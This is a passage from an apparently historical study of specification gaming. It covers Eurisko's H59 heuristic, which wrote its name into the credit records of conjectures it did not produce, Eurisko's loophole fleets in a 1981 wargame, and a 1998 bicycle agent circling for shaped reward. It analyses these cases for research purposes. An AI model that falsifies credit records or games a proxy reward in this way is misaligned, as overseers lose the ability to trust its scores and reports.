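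Johnson gives the only other known account from the period. In his version, the rule examined the pool of new concepts, found those with the highest Worth, and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. In Lenat's version, the rule looked at conjectures instead of concepts and added its name to a list of discoverers. The mechanism is the same, and conjectures were units in Eurisko, so the two accounts may describe a single operation. However, Johnson had interviewed Lenat and drew on his paper, so Johnson's article adds detail but does not independently confirm Lenat's account.

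Later summaries sometimes describe more than Lenat reported. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, describes "some heuristics" in Eurisko as behaving parasitically and "capturing the very criterion that scored them". Lenat describes one such rule, although his remark that this "generic type" of trick was hard to prevent suggests that he may have seen others. That rule, H59, falsified the evidence that the criterion used but, as far as Lenat describes, left the criterion itself unchanged. This difference affects what sort of repair would have stopped it.

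### Why a protected level was necessary

Deleting H59 would have left other rules free to do the same thing. A more general safeguard would have been to check that every listed discoverer had helped produce the conjecture. Eurisko's review of each rule already recorded the sort of information this check needed, such as the time and space the rule had used and the new units it had created. But Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so a rule could have altered any check Lenat added, or the records that the check used.

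The March 1981 log in SAILDART shows that Eurisko could edit even the definition of its score. While looking for useful variants of concepts, it copied the unit that described the Worth slot and, in the copy, changed the Worth of Worth from 305 to 71. It then found that the copy was indistinguishable from existing units in the respects that mattered and marked it for destruction, and no harm came of the change.

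Lenat found it "particularly difficult" to prevent tricks like H59's. He and his colleagues finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He does not list its contents or report whether any later rule got around it.

Protecting only the code that calculated Worth would not have stopped H59. By Lenat's description, H59 changed no code. It wrote a name in a slot, as ordinary heuristics did all the time. To stop it, the protected code would have had to control which rules could add a discoverer, or keep a separate record of which rule had produced what. Either safeguard would have worked only if rules had no other way to change the record of discoverers.

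The repair also reversed part of Lenat's original plan. He had represented Eurisko's control structure as units so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". He attributed the bugs to its inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. H59 was a different problem because its code worked, and a program that was better at programming might have produced more rules like it.

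People discovered the trick because the rule's extraordinarily high score led them to read it and watch it run. A rule that added its name to only one good conjecture in ten might have settled at a respectable 700 and gone unnoticed. But Lenat did check Eurisko's results every morning, at least during the wargame runs, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he "understood and liked". His judgement was a second source of credit that H59 could not alter.

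### The rule against machine-made rules

After H59, Lenat describes a second "bug" that he calls even stranger. During what he describes as a daring but ill-advised experiment by Eurisko, a heuristic arose under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko chose this heuristic, itself machine-made, as one of the first to eliminate, "and the problem solved itself".

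The rule depended on the same kind of record that H59 corrupted. Each unit recorded its creator, so Eurisko could distinguish machine-made rules from human ones. Lenat kept such information partly so that heuristics could find patterns in it, for instance among the units one person had entered.

Richard Forsyth retold the story in 1984, in the opening chapter of a book on expert systems. In his version, Eurisko first found that human rules tended to be better than its own, and then produced the heuristic "IF a rule is machine-made, THEN delete it". That heuristic was the first machine-made rule Eurisko erased. Forsyth gives a reason for the heuristic that is not in Lenat's paper, though he may have had it from another source, perhaps Lenat himself. He also turns "one of the first" into "the first", the kind of change that is common in retold stories. It makes the ending neater and removes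 the possibility that Eurisko lost some useful rules before the heuristic was deleted.

Lenat was right to call the outcome lucky. If the program had gone through $n$ machine-made rules in random order, it would have deleted an average of $(n-1)/2$ others before reaching this one, or ten if there were 21 such rules.

The two bugs often appear together, but the second is not a case of specification gaming. The rule did not raise any score. It was a bad rule that happened to apply to itself, so its deletion followed correctly from what it stated. H59, by contrast, would have kept receiving credit until someone looked.

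### Undeserved credit in classifier systems

A similar problem of credit arose in classifier systems, whose rules could not edit the records at all. John Holland, one of the founders of evolutionary computation, developed these systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Each system contains many simple rules, and each rule has a condition, an action and a number called its strength. The rules communicate by posting messages, and a rule whose condition matches a current message may bid to become active. The population of rules then evolves as strong rules reproduce and weak ones disappear.

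Holland assigned credit with a method called the bucket brigade. When a rule wins the right to act, it gives its bid, which is part of its strength, to the rule whose message activated it. Any reward from outside goes to the rules that are active when it arrives. Suppose rule A brings a robot to a door, and rule B responds by opening it and receives a reward of 100. Over many repetitions, B grows stronger and bids more until it gives A as much as it receives, so A also ends up receiving about 100 each time. Credit passes backwards along the chain, and no rule has to represent the whole plan.

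Suppose we add a rule C that does nothing useful but becomes active whenever the robot's sensors detect a door. If the system divides the reward among the active rules, B and C each get 50. B can then pass only 50 back to A. C passes nothing to A, because a message from the sensors, not from A, activated it. C is now as strong as B and will have as many offspring, while A, which is necessary for the reward, receives half as much as before.

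In the 1980s, Thomas Westerdale examined how the bucket brigade distributes reward and compared it with other schemes. In the 1990s, Eric Baum treated the problem as one of property rights. In his program Hayek, named after the economist, agents bid at auction to own the world, which gives them the right to act on it. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, changes the world if it can, collects any resulting reward, and then sells to the next bidder. Baum also required that agents never create money when they traded with one another. An agent can buy the world and do nothing, but since it has not made the world more valuable, it cannot count on selling it for more than it paid.

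H59 could add its name to a conjecture without paying anything, but under a rule like Baum's it would have had to buy its share of the credit from the actual discoverer. The comparison with rule C is limited, because rule C benefited from a poor method of assigning credit that it could not change, whereas H59 falsified the record of credit. If Hayek's agents had been able to edit the record of who owned the world, property rights would not have protected them. Eurisko therefore needed a protected record before a better method of sharing credit could help.

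### The recovered source code

For forty years nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this against the program. White_Flame recalls in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself, that the papers avoided technical detail, and that in later decades Lenat said he had no copy. Haase had to work from published descriptions. His 1987 paper analyses why AM stopped making new discoveries and what a successor would need, but does not discuss H59.

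The code turned up in November 2023, shortly after Lenat's death. A programmer known online as White_Flame was reading the thesis on AM, in which Lenat names the program's files and invites anyone who wants to "steal AM" to take them. A search for those names led to SAILDART, where Lenat's personal files had been password-protected during his lifetime. The files included AM, Eurisko and material for the wargame.

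White_Flame later added that another user had run Eurisko "with almost no changes". This was possible because volunteers had revived Medley Interlisp, a descendant of the Lisp system that Lenat used. Sengul (2024) describes versions of Medley for modern computers and one that runs in a web browser. A public copy of Lenat's program comes with instructions for compiling and starting it, and a setting from 0 to 100 controls how much it prints about its work.

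As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study of the recovered code, and no public report that anyone has found H59 in it or seen a similar rule emerge. *Beyond Fixed Representations* relies on the older literature when it discusses Eurisko's failures.

The Stanford archive may not contain H59. Eurisko created the rule during a run, so it would survive only if someone saved the program's knowledge afterwards, and Lenat had good reason to remove it. He did his later runs on Xerox machines, whose users could save the entire contents of memory without writing each change back to a source file. A copy saved that way might not have reached the archive.

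The date is uncertain too. Lenat added heuristics H61 to H63 for the wargame, and the wargame units he prints date from June 1981. If he numbered rules in order, H59 existed by about then. The log of 29 March 1981 comes from roughly the right period, but the machine-made rules in its first ninety tasks have names such as H1-1 and H1-2, and none of those tasks involves H59.

A practical test would be to write a rule by hand that adds its own name to the credit for every highly rated conjecture, then watch its Worth. Waiting for the running program to produce such a rule again would be a poor test, because that depends on random alterations and the surviving version may already contain the protected level. If the handwritten rule's score climbed towards 1000, the experiment would confirm the mechanism Lenat described and reveal the formula he left out, but it would not show that Eurisko had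 once found the trick on its own.

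## How Eurisko won a wargame through loopholes in the rules

Unlike H59, Eurisko's wargame fleets had to prove themselves in public, against players who knew the rules well.

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, a fleet-design contest within the science-fiction game Traveller. Its publisher, Game Designers' Workshop (GDW), ran a tournament at Origins, a national wargame convention held in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981. The tournament had six single-elimination rounds, so it had at most 64 entrants. The winner of each battle entered the next with the whole fleet restored.

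Each entrant had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on ships. More than a hundred pages of rules set the prices and the trade-offs between armour, weapons, fuel and agility, which is a ship's ability to dodge. The fleet as a whole also had to meet conditions, and a player quotes the 1981 ones from the rulebook in *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion that Pete started. Technology could not exceed level 12, and the fleet could have no more than 200 pilots. The fleet had to be able to travel a set distance between stars and refuel from gas giants, and every craft needed a minimum acceleration. Lenat thought the game suited Eurisko partly because the designs of the two fleets settled most battles.

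### How the program searched

Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 units, added by hand, that covered weapons, types of damage and fleet battles. He also supplied a respectable-looking starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast, moderately armoured and built around one huge gun. A ship had about 50 parameters with around ten possible values each, giving roughly $10^{50}$ designs for a single ship, too many for the program to try them all.

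Eurisko altered the fleet, discarded illegal variants and simulated battles between the rest, each taking two to 30 minutes. After each battle it identified the differences between winner and loser and proposed several general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winning design. It tested these rules on records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one and violated the others, and simulated battles between those fleets. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The program then kept all the candidates, lowered their Worth slightly and tried a very different design next.

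The alterations were random at first, but a pattern emerged in which more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour worked better. Eurisko turned these lessons into design rules, which narrowed the alterations it tried later. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, and by 1983 he put the total at 1,300 hours on Xerox Lisp machines. Johnson reports some 10,000 battles, which would average just under eight minutes each if all the machine time went on fighting. That average fits the range Lenat gives.

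One of the program's most general rules was that the best choice in fleet design is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Most of its final ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and carried one of each minor weapon instead of none. Dantzig's diets had gone to the limits because stopping short of a limit never improves a linear objective. The wargame's rules had steps and exceptions, so a small departure from the extreme could bring a large benefit.

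### The 1981 fleet and its loopholes

The tenth issue of GDW's Traveller magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, printed the winning fleet, according to *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 mailing-list exchange by Munn, Clark and colleagues. Clark described the fleet from the magazine, and another player posted a full listing from a separate collection of ship designs. Both give the same numbers of ships. The purposes in the table come from Lenat's account and from players' deductions in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a discussion started by collins355.

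| Class | Number | Tons each | Agility | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Heavily armoured missile ship for the main line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Tanker, probably there to meet the refuelling condition |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carrier of one large gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Killer of small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | "Lifeboat" that was very hard to hit |
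| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Unknown |

The prices also support the listing. At list price, the 96 ships cost 1.23 trillion credits, well over the budget. But in a player's reconstruction of the Eurisko class, in the thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, each ship costs 80 percent of list price, plus a single fee of 21 percent for the class. If the same terms applied to all six classes, the fleet cost 998.6 billion credits. A faulty or invented list would be unlikely to total so close to the budget.

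The main ships were hollowed-out asteroids. A player in doomhunk's thread *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments* explains that the rules gave such a hull six extra levels of armour. In the reconstruction, the hull costs about 8 million credits out of nearly 13 billion. With 18 levels of armour, the ship was immune to almost everything except the largest meson guns, which only a few ships in any fleet could carry. It also stayed below 20,000 tons, the size at which ships became easier to hit.

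Most of these ships carried a single laser among about 50 batteries of weapons, and Lenat says its only use was to absorb damage. Hans Rancke, one of the players in the 1995 exchange, reached the same conclusion from the listing. He recalled that the rules let the defender choose which weapon of a given kind a hit destroyed, so the defender could sacrifice a useless laser to save a missile battery. The rule presumably existed to keep the bookkeeping simple.

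Eurisko discovered the lifeboat by accident. In one simulated battle a fleet that was otherwise terrible could not be finished off, because its last ship was too small and agile for the enemy's guns to hit. The rules also allowed a player to withdraw damaged ships from the front line and repair them. Lenat could thus leave one unhittable ship in front, repair everything behind it and start the battle again, as often as he liked. His opponent could use the pause for repairs as well, but only Lenat could call for one. If he could always withdraw in time, a fleet with a chance $p$ of winning each engagement would win at least one of $k$ engagements with probability

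$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

For a weak fleet with $p = 0.2$, that is 89 percent after ten engagements. Eurisko then looked for something that could destroy a lifeboat, in case an opponent brought one. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best aiming computer and one enormous accelerator gun. This design was nearly worthless against ordinary ships.

The rule for crew losses had a rounding flaw. A hit on the crew reduced it to the largest power of ten below its current size, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before. Lenat doesn't say which fleet used this trick. No ship in the 1981 listing has a crew of 101, though the figure for the four Cisors is missing.

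Players have argued most about the fuel. The ships met the travel condition by carrying fuel in external drop tanks, which left more room inside and could be jettisoned before a battle. Kenneth Hagler pointed out in the 1995 exchange that none of the ships could leave without its tanks. In a longer campaign, an enemy could shoot the tanks off, retreat and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of power. He conceded that this did not matter in a tournament. A player in another part of *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* thinks the referees should have disqualified the fleet. Another replies that tanks were legal until 1983, which Lenat's paper supports by listing their removal among the changes planned for that year.

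### A typical battle, exchange by exchange

Nearly all of Lenat's opponents entered fleets of about twenty highly agile, thinly armoured ships, each with one huge gun. Lenat describes how a battle against such a fleet usually went.

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 5 | Not given | 0 |

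In the first exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost three times as many ships as it sank. But it lost only 16 percent of its ships, while the opponent lost 25 percent, so the opponent's firepower fell faster.

Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law, a formula for battles of attrition. Let $E$ and $O$ be the numbers of ships on Eurisko's side and the opponent's. Let $a$ be the rate at which one of Eurisko's ships sinks enemy ships, and $b$ the rate for one of the opponent's. If both sides fire continuously,

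$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -bO, \qquad \frac{dO}{dt} = -aE,$$

and it follows that $aE^2 - bO^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. Eurisko's side wins if $aE^2$ is the larger term. The first exchange gives $b = 15/20 = 0.75$ and $a = 5/96 \approx 0.052$, so one opposing ship did the work of about 14 of Eurisko's. Because the numbers are squared, however, Eurisko needed only $\sqrt{14.4} \approx 3.8$ times as many ships to break even, and it had 4.8 times as many.

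Lenat's figures are approximate. He counts all 96 ships as firing, although the small craft travelled inside larger ones and he says the special ships never had to come forward. At constant rates, the fourth exchange would have left about 56 ships against 4. He describes heavier losses than that in the second half of the battle, perhaps because many ships were already damaged. Few opponents can have fought to the end. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot, and most of the later ones gave up during the first or second exchange.

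GDW's designers had also used a computer. According to Lenat, they built a detailed linear programming model of the game, which convinced them that about 20 giant ships made the best fleet. He does not describe the model's objective function, so we can only infer why it missed the swarm. A linear objective gives each ship a fixed value, but under Lanchester's law a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers. A giant gun's value also depends on its target, since sinking a ship that cost 10 billion credits does far less damage than sinking one that cost 50 billion.

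In the final, Lenat faced another fleet of heavily armoured ships with low agility and few large weapons. His opponent had no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. Lenat explained how he would retreat, repair and restart whenever he was losing. His opponent did a few calculations and surrendered. Pete considers the armoured swarm fair play but the lifeboat tactic "way over the line", and wishes the referee had forbidden it and let the two fleets fight.

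By Lenat's own account, the runner-up had arrived at a similar but less extreme design, which matters when judging the program. The title also matters less than it may appear. *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a hobby blog, records two other Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments in 1981, at conventions in New Jersey and Wisconsin, both won by fleets it calls conventional. The three winners never played one another, so Lenat's claim that Eurisko became the top-ranked player in the United States depends on treating Origins as the national championship.

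### New rules and a different fleet

GDW changed the rules for 1982. Among other things, it banned repairs to damaged ships during a battle, which made the lifeboat nearly useless. Lenat presents the changes as a response to Eurisko's victory, which is probably true of the ban on repairs. Other changes were already planned. Under the existing rulebook, the maximum technology level was due to rise from 12 in 1981 to 13 in 1982 and 14 in 1983, and higher levels made engines and large guns cheaper.

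Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the final rules for the 1982 tournament came out only about a week beforehand. In 1981 that would have left too little time to find a winning fleet. But many of Eurisko's more general rules still applied, including the preference for near-extremes, which this time led to a ship with almost no defences. Most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armour. The fleet still carried no large guns, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had the year before. It won in Baltimore, where the last opponent again resigned without firing.

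No complete list of the 1982 fleet is known, though Pete and *Note to Self* both report looking for one. The most famous story about the fleet, that its damaged ships sank themselves, appears in a 2009 article by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, which the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions* quotes at length. Lenat told Gladwell that the new rules rewarded the agility of the fleet as a whole, and that any damaged ship "would sink itself" to raise the fleet's agility again. This would work if a fleet was only as agile as its slowest ship, because losing that ship would then improve the score. A player in Pete's thread objects that the published rules didn't provide for scuttling ships. He concludes that the tournament must have had extra rules or that a referee made a ruling on the day. Without the 1982 tournament rules, nobody can tell whether the trick was legal or even necessary.

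### Why Lenat stopped

Lenat ends the account of the game in his 1983 paper by looking forward to the next tournament, and he mentions no request to stay away. The earliest known account of such a request comes from Johnson, who interviewed Lenat the following year. In Johnson's account, the organisers were unhappy about the second win and "basically asked us not to compete again". They told Lenat they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983. Lenat said he did not want that to happen.

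Gladwell's article repeats the story and adds that the directors thought computer-designed fleets violated the spirit of the event. Some players later described the request as a ban. All the detailed versions seem to go back to Lenat, and GDW does not appear to have published its own account. The story is plausible, since the organisers were running a tournament for people who enjoyed designing fleets themselves. One player in doomhunk's thread compares the situation to finding the New York Yankees in an office softball league. But only one witness reported the threat to end the tournaments altogether.

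Where accounts conflict, the 1983 paper and the published fleet list are more reliable than later versions. Gladwell quotes Lenat as saying that the 1981 ships had "absolutely no defense and no mobility" and would sink if hit once, but the ships in the published list had very heavy armour. The description does not fit the 1982 fleet either, because those ships had no armour but were fast. Lenat was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, and the simplest explanation is that he had merged the two fleets in his memory. Gladwell also writes that a hundred computers ran for ten hours a night for about a month. That is some 30,000 hours, more than twenty times the total in Lenat's paper.

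### How much of the win belonged to the program

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He wrote that the program had produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he had noticed the rest and corrected errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. He thought neither could have won alone. The percentages are an impression, since he never compared runs with and without his intervention. He also translated the rulebook into units, chose the starting fleet and rewarded the rules he liked, so his taste helped determine which designs survived. Gladwell's statement that Lenat gave Eurisko no advice or strategic direction is therefore wrong.

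A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online discussion, suspects that even 40 percent of the credit is too much for Eurisko, because Lenat was promoting his software. On this view, Lenat won the tournament himself and used Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Lenat did have that motive, but if he had been intent on promotion, he might have claimed more than a minority share for Eurisko. Clark reports that the magazine called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer, so its coverage is good evidence that Lenat won with these ships but doesn't show how he designed them.

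The fleet list includes three Bees, fighters that cannot dodge and for which experienced players have found no use. Their presence may be a sign that a program drew up the list. They cost about 0.04 percent of the budget, and one player suggests that the program was spending what remained and that Lenat left the result alone. This is weak evidence at most, since a person with spare credits might have done the same.

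A more serious doubt is whether winning required a program as elaborate as Eurisko. In a later part of *Eurisko and TCS*, a player with some training in AI argues that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with simulated battles could have optimised the fleet. Another is sceptical, because the software would have to fight each kind of fleet competently before it could tell which was better. Lenat's simulator must have been good enough for that, since Eurisko's fleets beat human players. The runner-up's similar fleet also suggests that the rules strongly favoured armoured swarms, and that a patient person could find one. The victories alone cannot show how much Eurisko's ability to revise its own rules added to trial and error.

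Nobody is known to have reproduced the result, but the recovered Eurisko files make a fair test more practical than before. Researchers could give a simple random search the same simulator, the same starting fleet and as much computation as a 1981 machine could do in 1,300 hours, then see whether it also found the swarm and the lifeboat. If it did, the tournament wins would be much stronger evidence of loopholes in Traveller's rules than of Eurisko's abilities.

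### Whose intentions the fleets defeated

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen. He did not claim to have learned anything about naval warfare, and few of Eurisko's findings would apply to real ships. He did not consider this a failure, because his goal was to win the tournament. He expected any hundred-page model of the world to be incomplete. He also thought the program's lack of common sense helped it, because most players were applying analogues of real-life rules.

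By Lenat's standard, the fleets were a success and not specification gaming. But GDW's designers had also written a specification. They set the budget, the constraints and the conditions for victory, and they expected these to produce contests between recognisable battle fleets. A lifeboat that could not be destroyed met every written condition but defeated that purpose, so by the designers' standard it was specification gaming. Karl Sims's swimmers exploited arithmetic errors in a simulator, whereas Eurisko exploited flaws in the rules themselves, so its tricks also worked at a table in San Mateo against human opponents playing by the printed rules.

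The armoured swarm is harder to classify as gaming in the same sense, because preferring many cheap ships to a few expensive ones is a reasonable strategy, and a human player had nearly the same idea. The crew of 101 is a clearer case, since it worked only because of how the rules rounded a number.

Like Dantzig's caps on bouillon and bran, each of GDW's repairs removed a particular excess. Lenat reports that the 1982 rules closed off the old useful combinations but opened up new ones. GDW could have used the program to test its rules before publishing them. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a player quotes Don McKinney as saying he once asked Loren Wiseman why GDW never consulted Lenat about changes that would produce the kind of fleets it wanted. Wiseman answered, "um... because we didn't think to ask?"

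## Reward loops in 1990s reinforcement learning

In the wargame tournaments, only winning a battle counted, so a fleet gained nothing by coming close. Designers of reinforcement learning systems, by contrast, often rewarded an agent for getting closer to a goal as well as for reaching it. In the best-documented case of the 1990s, an agent on a simulated bicycle earned rewards for approaching its goal but rode in circles instead of going there.

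### Why researchers rewarded progress

An agent that learns from reward has to receive some before it can learn anything. Suppose a task takes 20 correct actions in a row, with three actions to choose from each time, and the only reward comes at the end. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in $3^{20}$ attempts, or 3.5 billion. Every failed attempt earns zero, whether it went wrong at the first action or the nineteenth. If the designer adds a small reward for each correct action, the agent can find each one in at most three tries, and so needs at most 60 for the whole task.

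The idea of rewarding partial success, known as shaping, came from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had studied it in the 1930s, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped a response by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. A page on shaping from EPFL, a Swiss university, reproduces his example of a bird and a spot in its cage. The bird might never produce the complete response on its own, so the trainer first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot. Once the bird does this often, the trainer withholds food until it also moves a little towards the spot, and continues in this way until the bird produces the complete response.

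In 1992 Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto proposed shaping to speed up reinforcement learning. Two years later Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti wrote about shaping robots, and Maja Matarić proposed building a designer's knowledge of a task into the reward. She used "progress estimators", which measured how well a robot was doing before it finished its task. Some researchers also used "shaping" to mean training an agent on a series of gradually harder tasks. Unlike extra rewards, which change the quantity the agent maximises, this method changes what it practises on.

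Extra rewards written into a program also differ from Skinner's food because a fixed reward function gives the same reward for an early step however often the agent repeats it. Skinner's trainer stopped rewarding a turn of the head once the bird had learned it, so a bird that kept turning towards the spot and away again would soon have received no food. According to the course slides from Brown University, constantly adjusting rewards may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but it is less clear that anyone can or should do so with a robot.

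### Learning to balance

Jette Randløv was a doctoral student in Preben Alstrøm's reinforcement learning group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. In January 1998, she described the first part of the bicycle project in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). Randløv (1998) points out that an agent trained by reward and punishment could learn to do things that no human knows how to do, because the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. She adds that the designer must choose the reward so that an agent that maximises it will solve the task.

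For balancing, that condition was easy to meet. The bicycle was a computer simulation with one simplification, a vertical front fork, which made the equations easier to derive but the bicycle harder to ride. At each time step the agent received five numbers:

- the angle at which the bicycle was leaning
- how fast that angle was changing
- how fast that change was itself speeding up or slowing down
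- the angle of the handlebars
- how fast the handlebars were turning

The agent then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight to one side. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Randløv that uses the same task, describes nine possible combinations. The reward was −1 when the bicycle fell over and 0 at every other step, so an agent could only do well by staying upright.

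The learning algorithm was Sarsa(λ), named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action from which it learns. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it compares the old estimate with what has just happened:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t).$$

If $\delta_t$ is negative, things have turned out worse than estimated, and the algorithm lowers the estimate. A fall usually results from several earlier mistakes, so the algorithm also adjusts the estimates for recent choices, each in proportion to a number called its eligibility trace. The algorithm sets this trace to 1 when it makes the choice, then multiplies it by $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. Randløv and Alstrøm used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a $\lambda$ of 0.95, so a trace halved in about 11 steps.

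The longest of the agent's first 151 rides covered seven metres. It later managed 30 to 40 metres, and training ended when it stayed up for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 kilometres. Averaged over 40 agents, learning took about 500 rides, nearly all of which ended in a fall. Cook later reported in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that an earlier reinforcement learning approach, evidently this one, needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. The two numbers may measure different things, since Randløv's is an average for balancing alone.

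Cook's remark about straight lines fits the Danish article. Its map of all of one agent's practice rides spans three quarters of a kilometre from top to bottom, but a completed ride was 2.8 kilometres long. Unless the map was extremely wide, the agent must have turned a good deal even before it was given a destination, when it was only learning to balance. It had no reason to ride straight, because the five numbers it received did not include its position or heading, and the reward was the same in every direction.

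### Circles around the starting point

Randløv and Alstrøm's conference paper, published later in 1998, added a destination, so the agent had to balance and steer for a particular place at the same time. They called this problem "not as straightforward as it may seem". An agent that had only just learned to stay upright would hardly ever reach a distant goal by luck, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal.

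The encyclopedia article *Reward hacking* quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres "around the starting point". They explained that the reward function rewarded this behaviour and that circles of a certain size are physically very stable on a bicycle. They concluded that reward functions with several components need very careful design, and they later solved the combined problem.

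The original wording puts the circles near the start, but later writers have put them around the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent circles the goal "at varying distances" and collects reward indefinitely. The difference affects the explanation, because a bicycle riding in a perfect circle centred on the goal never gets any closer to it and would earn no reward. The 2025 version avoids this problem only because the distances vary.

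The Brown University slides describe the reward differently. In their version, the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the accumulated balancing rewards may outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The agent may then keep circling if turning towards the goal risks a fall. A badly scaled reward could cause this, but Randløv and Alstrøm reported a different fault. Their balancing task gave no reward for staying upright, and they attributed the circles to the reward for approaching the goal.

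### Whether circling earned more than riding straight

The story is usually taken to show that circling was the better choice under the reward as written. *Reward Shaping*, a set of study notes by FF (2021), says explicitly that the bicycle does better by going round in a cycle than by going to the goal. This claim compares the total reward from circling with the total reward from going to the goal, and one can estimate both.

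A bicycle travelling at 2.8 metres a second around a circle with a radius of 30 metres completes a lap of about 188 metres in 67 seconds. If the goal is 1,000 metres from the start, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to it in one half of the lap and 60 metres farther away in the other. If the agent earns one point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses none for moving away, it earns 60 points a lap. This is a reward loop, because the agent finishes each lap in the position and heading from which it began and can earn the same points again.

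Riding straight at the goal earns more while it lasts. It brings in 2.8 points every second, whereas circling averages

$$\frac{2R}{2\pi R} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

points for each metre ridden, or 0.9 points a second. The radius $R$ cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a circle of 20 metres as for one of 50. Circling can catch up only after the other rider has reached the goal and stopped earning. The straight ride collects its 1,000 points in about six minutes. The circling agent passes that total during its seventeenth lap, after almost 19 minutes.

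An agent that simply added up its rewards over an unlimited ride would therefore prefer to circle. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent discounted them, and a factor of 0.99 per step makes the distant future nearly worthless. How much time that leaves depends on the length of a step. Call it $h$ seconds. The discounted value of riding straight for the 357 seconds to the goal is

$$2.8\,h \cdot \frac{1 - 0.99^{\,357/h}}{1 - 0.99}.$$

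The table compares this with the value of circling forever, for an agent that starts facing the goal. It omits any reward for arriving, which would only increase the value of riding straight.

| Length of a time step | Weight of a reward one lap later | Points for riding straight | Points for circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | Practically zero | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 percent | 28 | 18 |
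| 1 second | 51 percent | 272 | 91 |

Circling earns more than riding straight only if a step lasts more than about nine seconds. Even with a goal only 200 metres away, steps would have to last nearly two seconds. A bicycle simulation could not have used steps that long, because the longest of the agent's first 151 rides lasted about two and a half seconds at this speed, and the agent had to correct its steering repeatedly during that ride. The exact form of the reward makes little difference. If the agent earned a fixed amount for every step that brought it closer, however slightly, circling would earn about half as much as riding straight, and steps would still have to last more than five seconds for circling to earn more.

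The circles were thus probably not the best policy under the written reward, but the first row of the table suggests why the agent could settle into them. With steps of a hundredth of a second, an agent facing the goal loses less than one percent by starting a wide circle instead of riding on, because by the time the curve takes it off course, the rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. On the far side of the circle, with the goal directly behind it, the agent has to ride a quarter of a lap, or 17 seconds, before it receives any reward. A tighter turn would bring the next reward sooner, but at that step length even a reward five seconds away counts for less than one percent of its value. A tighter turn may also end in a fall, while the wide curve was safe and the agent had been riding in curves since it learned to balance.

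Randløv and Alstrøm's own explanation fits this calculation better than the retellings do. They correctly wrote that the reward function rewarded circling, and they mentioned that the circles were stable, which later versions often omit. They did not claim that circling was better than every alternative. Riding to a goal was also possible, and Cook later steered a bicycle towards a chosen goal with a network of only two artificial neurons.

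This makes the bicycle a different kind of failure from Dantzig's diet of vinegar. The vinegar was the correct answer to the problem as Dantzig had written it, so a better optimiser would also have returned it, whereas a better learner on the bicycle might well have found the straight ride. The bicycle reward was still a poor proxy, and it was hackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues later defined. An agent that rode straight for 990 metres and then swerved away could earn more than one that reached the goal by a long, winding route.

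The simplest fix is to subtract points for retreat at the same rate as the agent gains them for approach. Each lap then gains 60 points and loses 60, so the loop is worth nothing apart from a small effect of discounting. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved which shaping rewards of this general kind are safe.

### The soccer agent that stayed beside the ball

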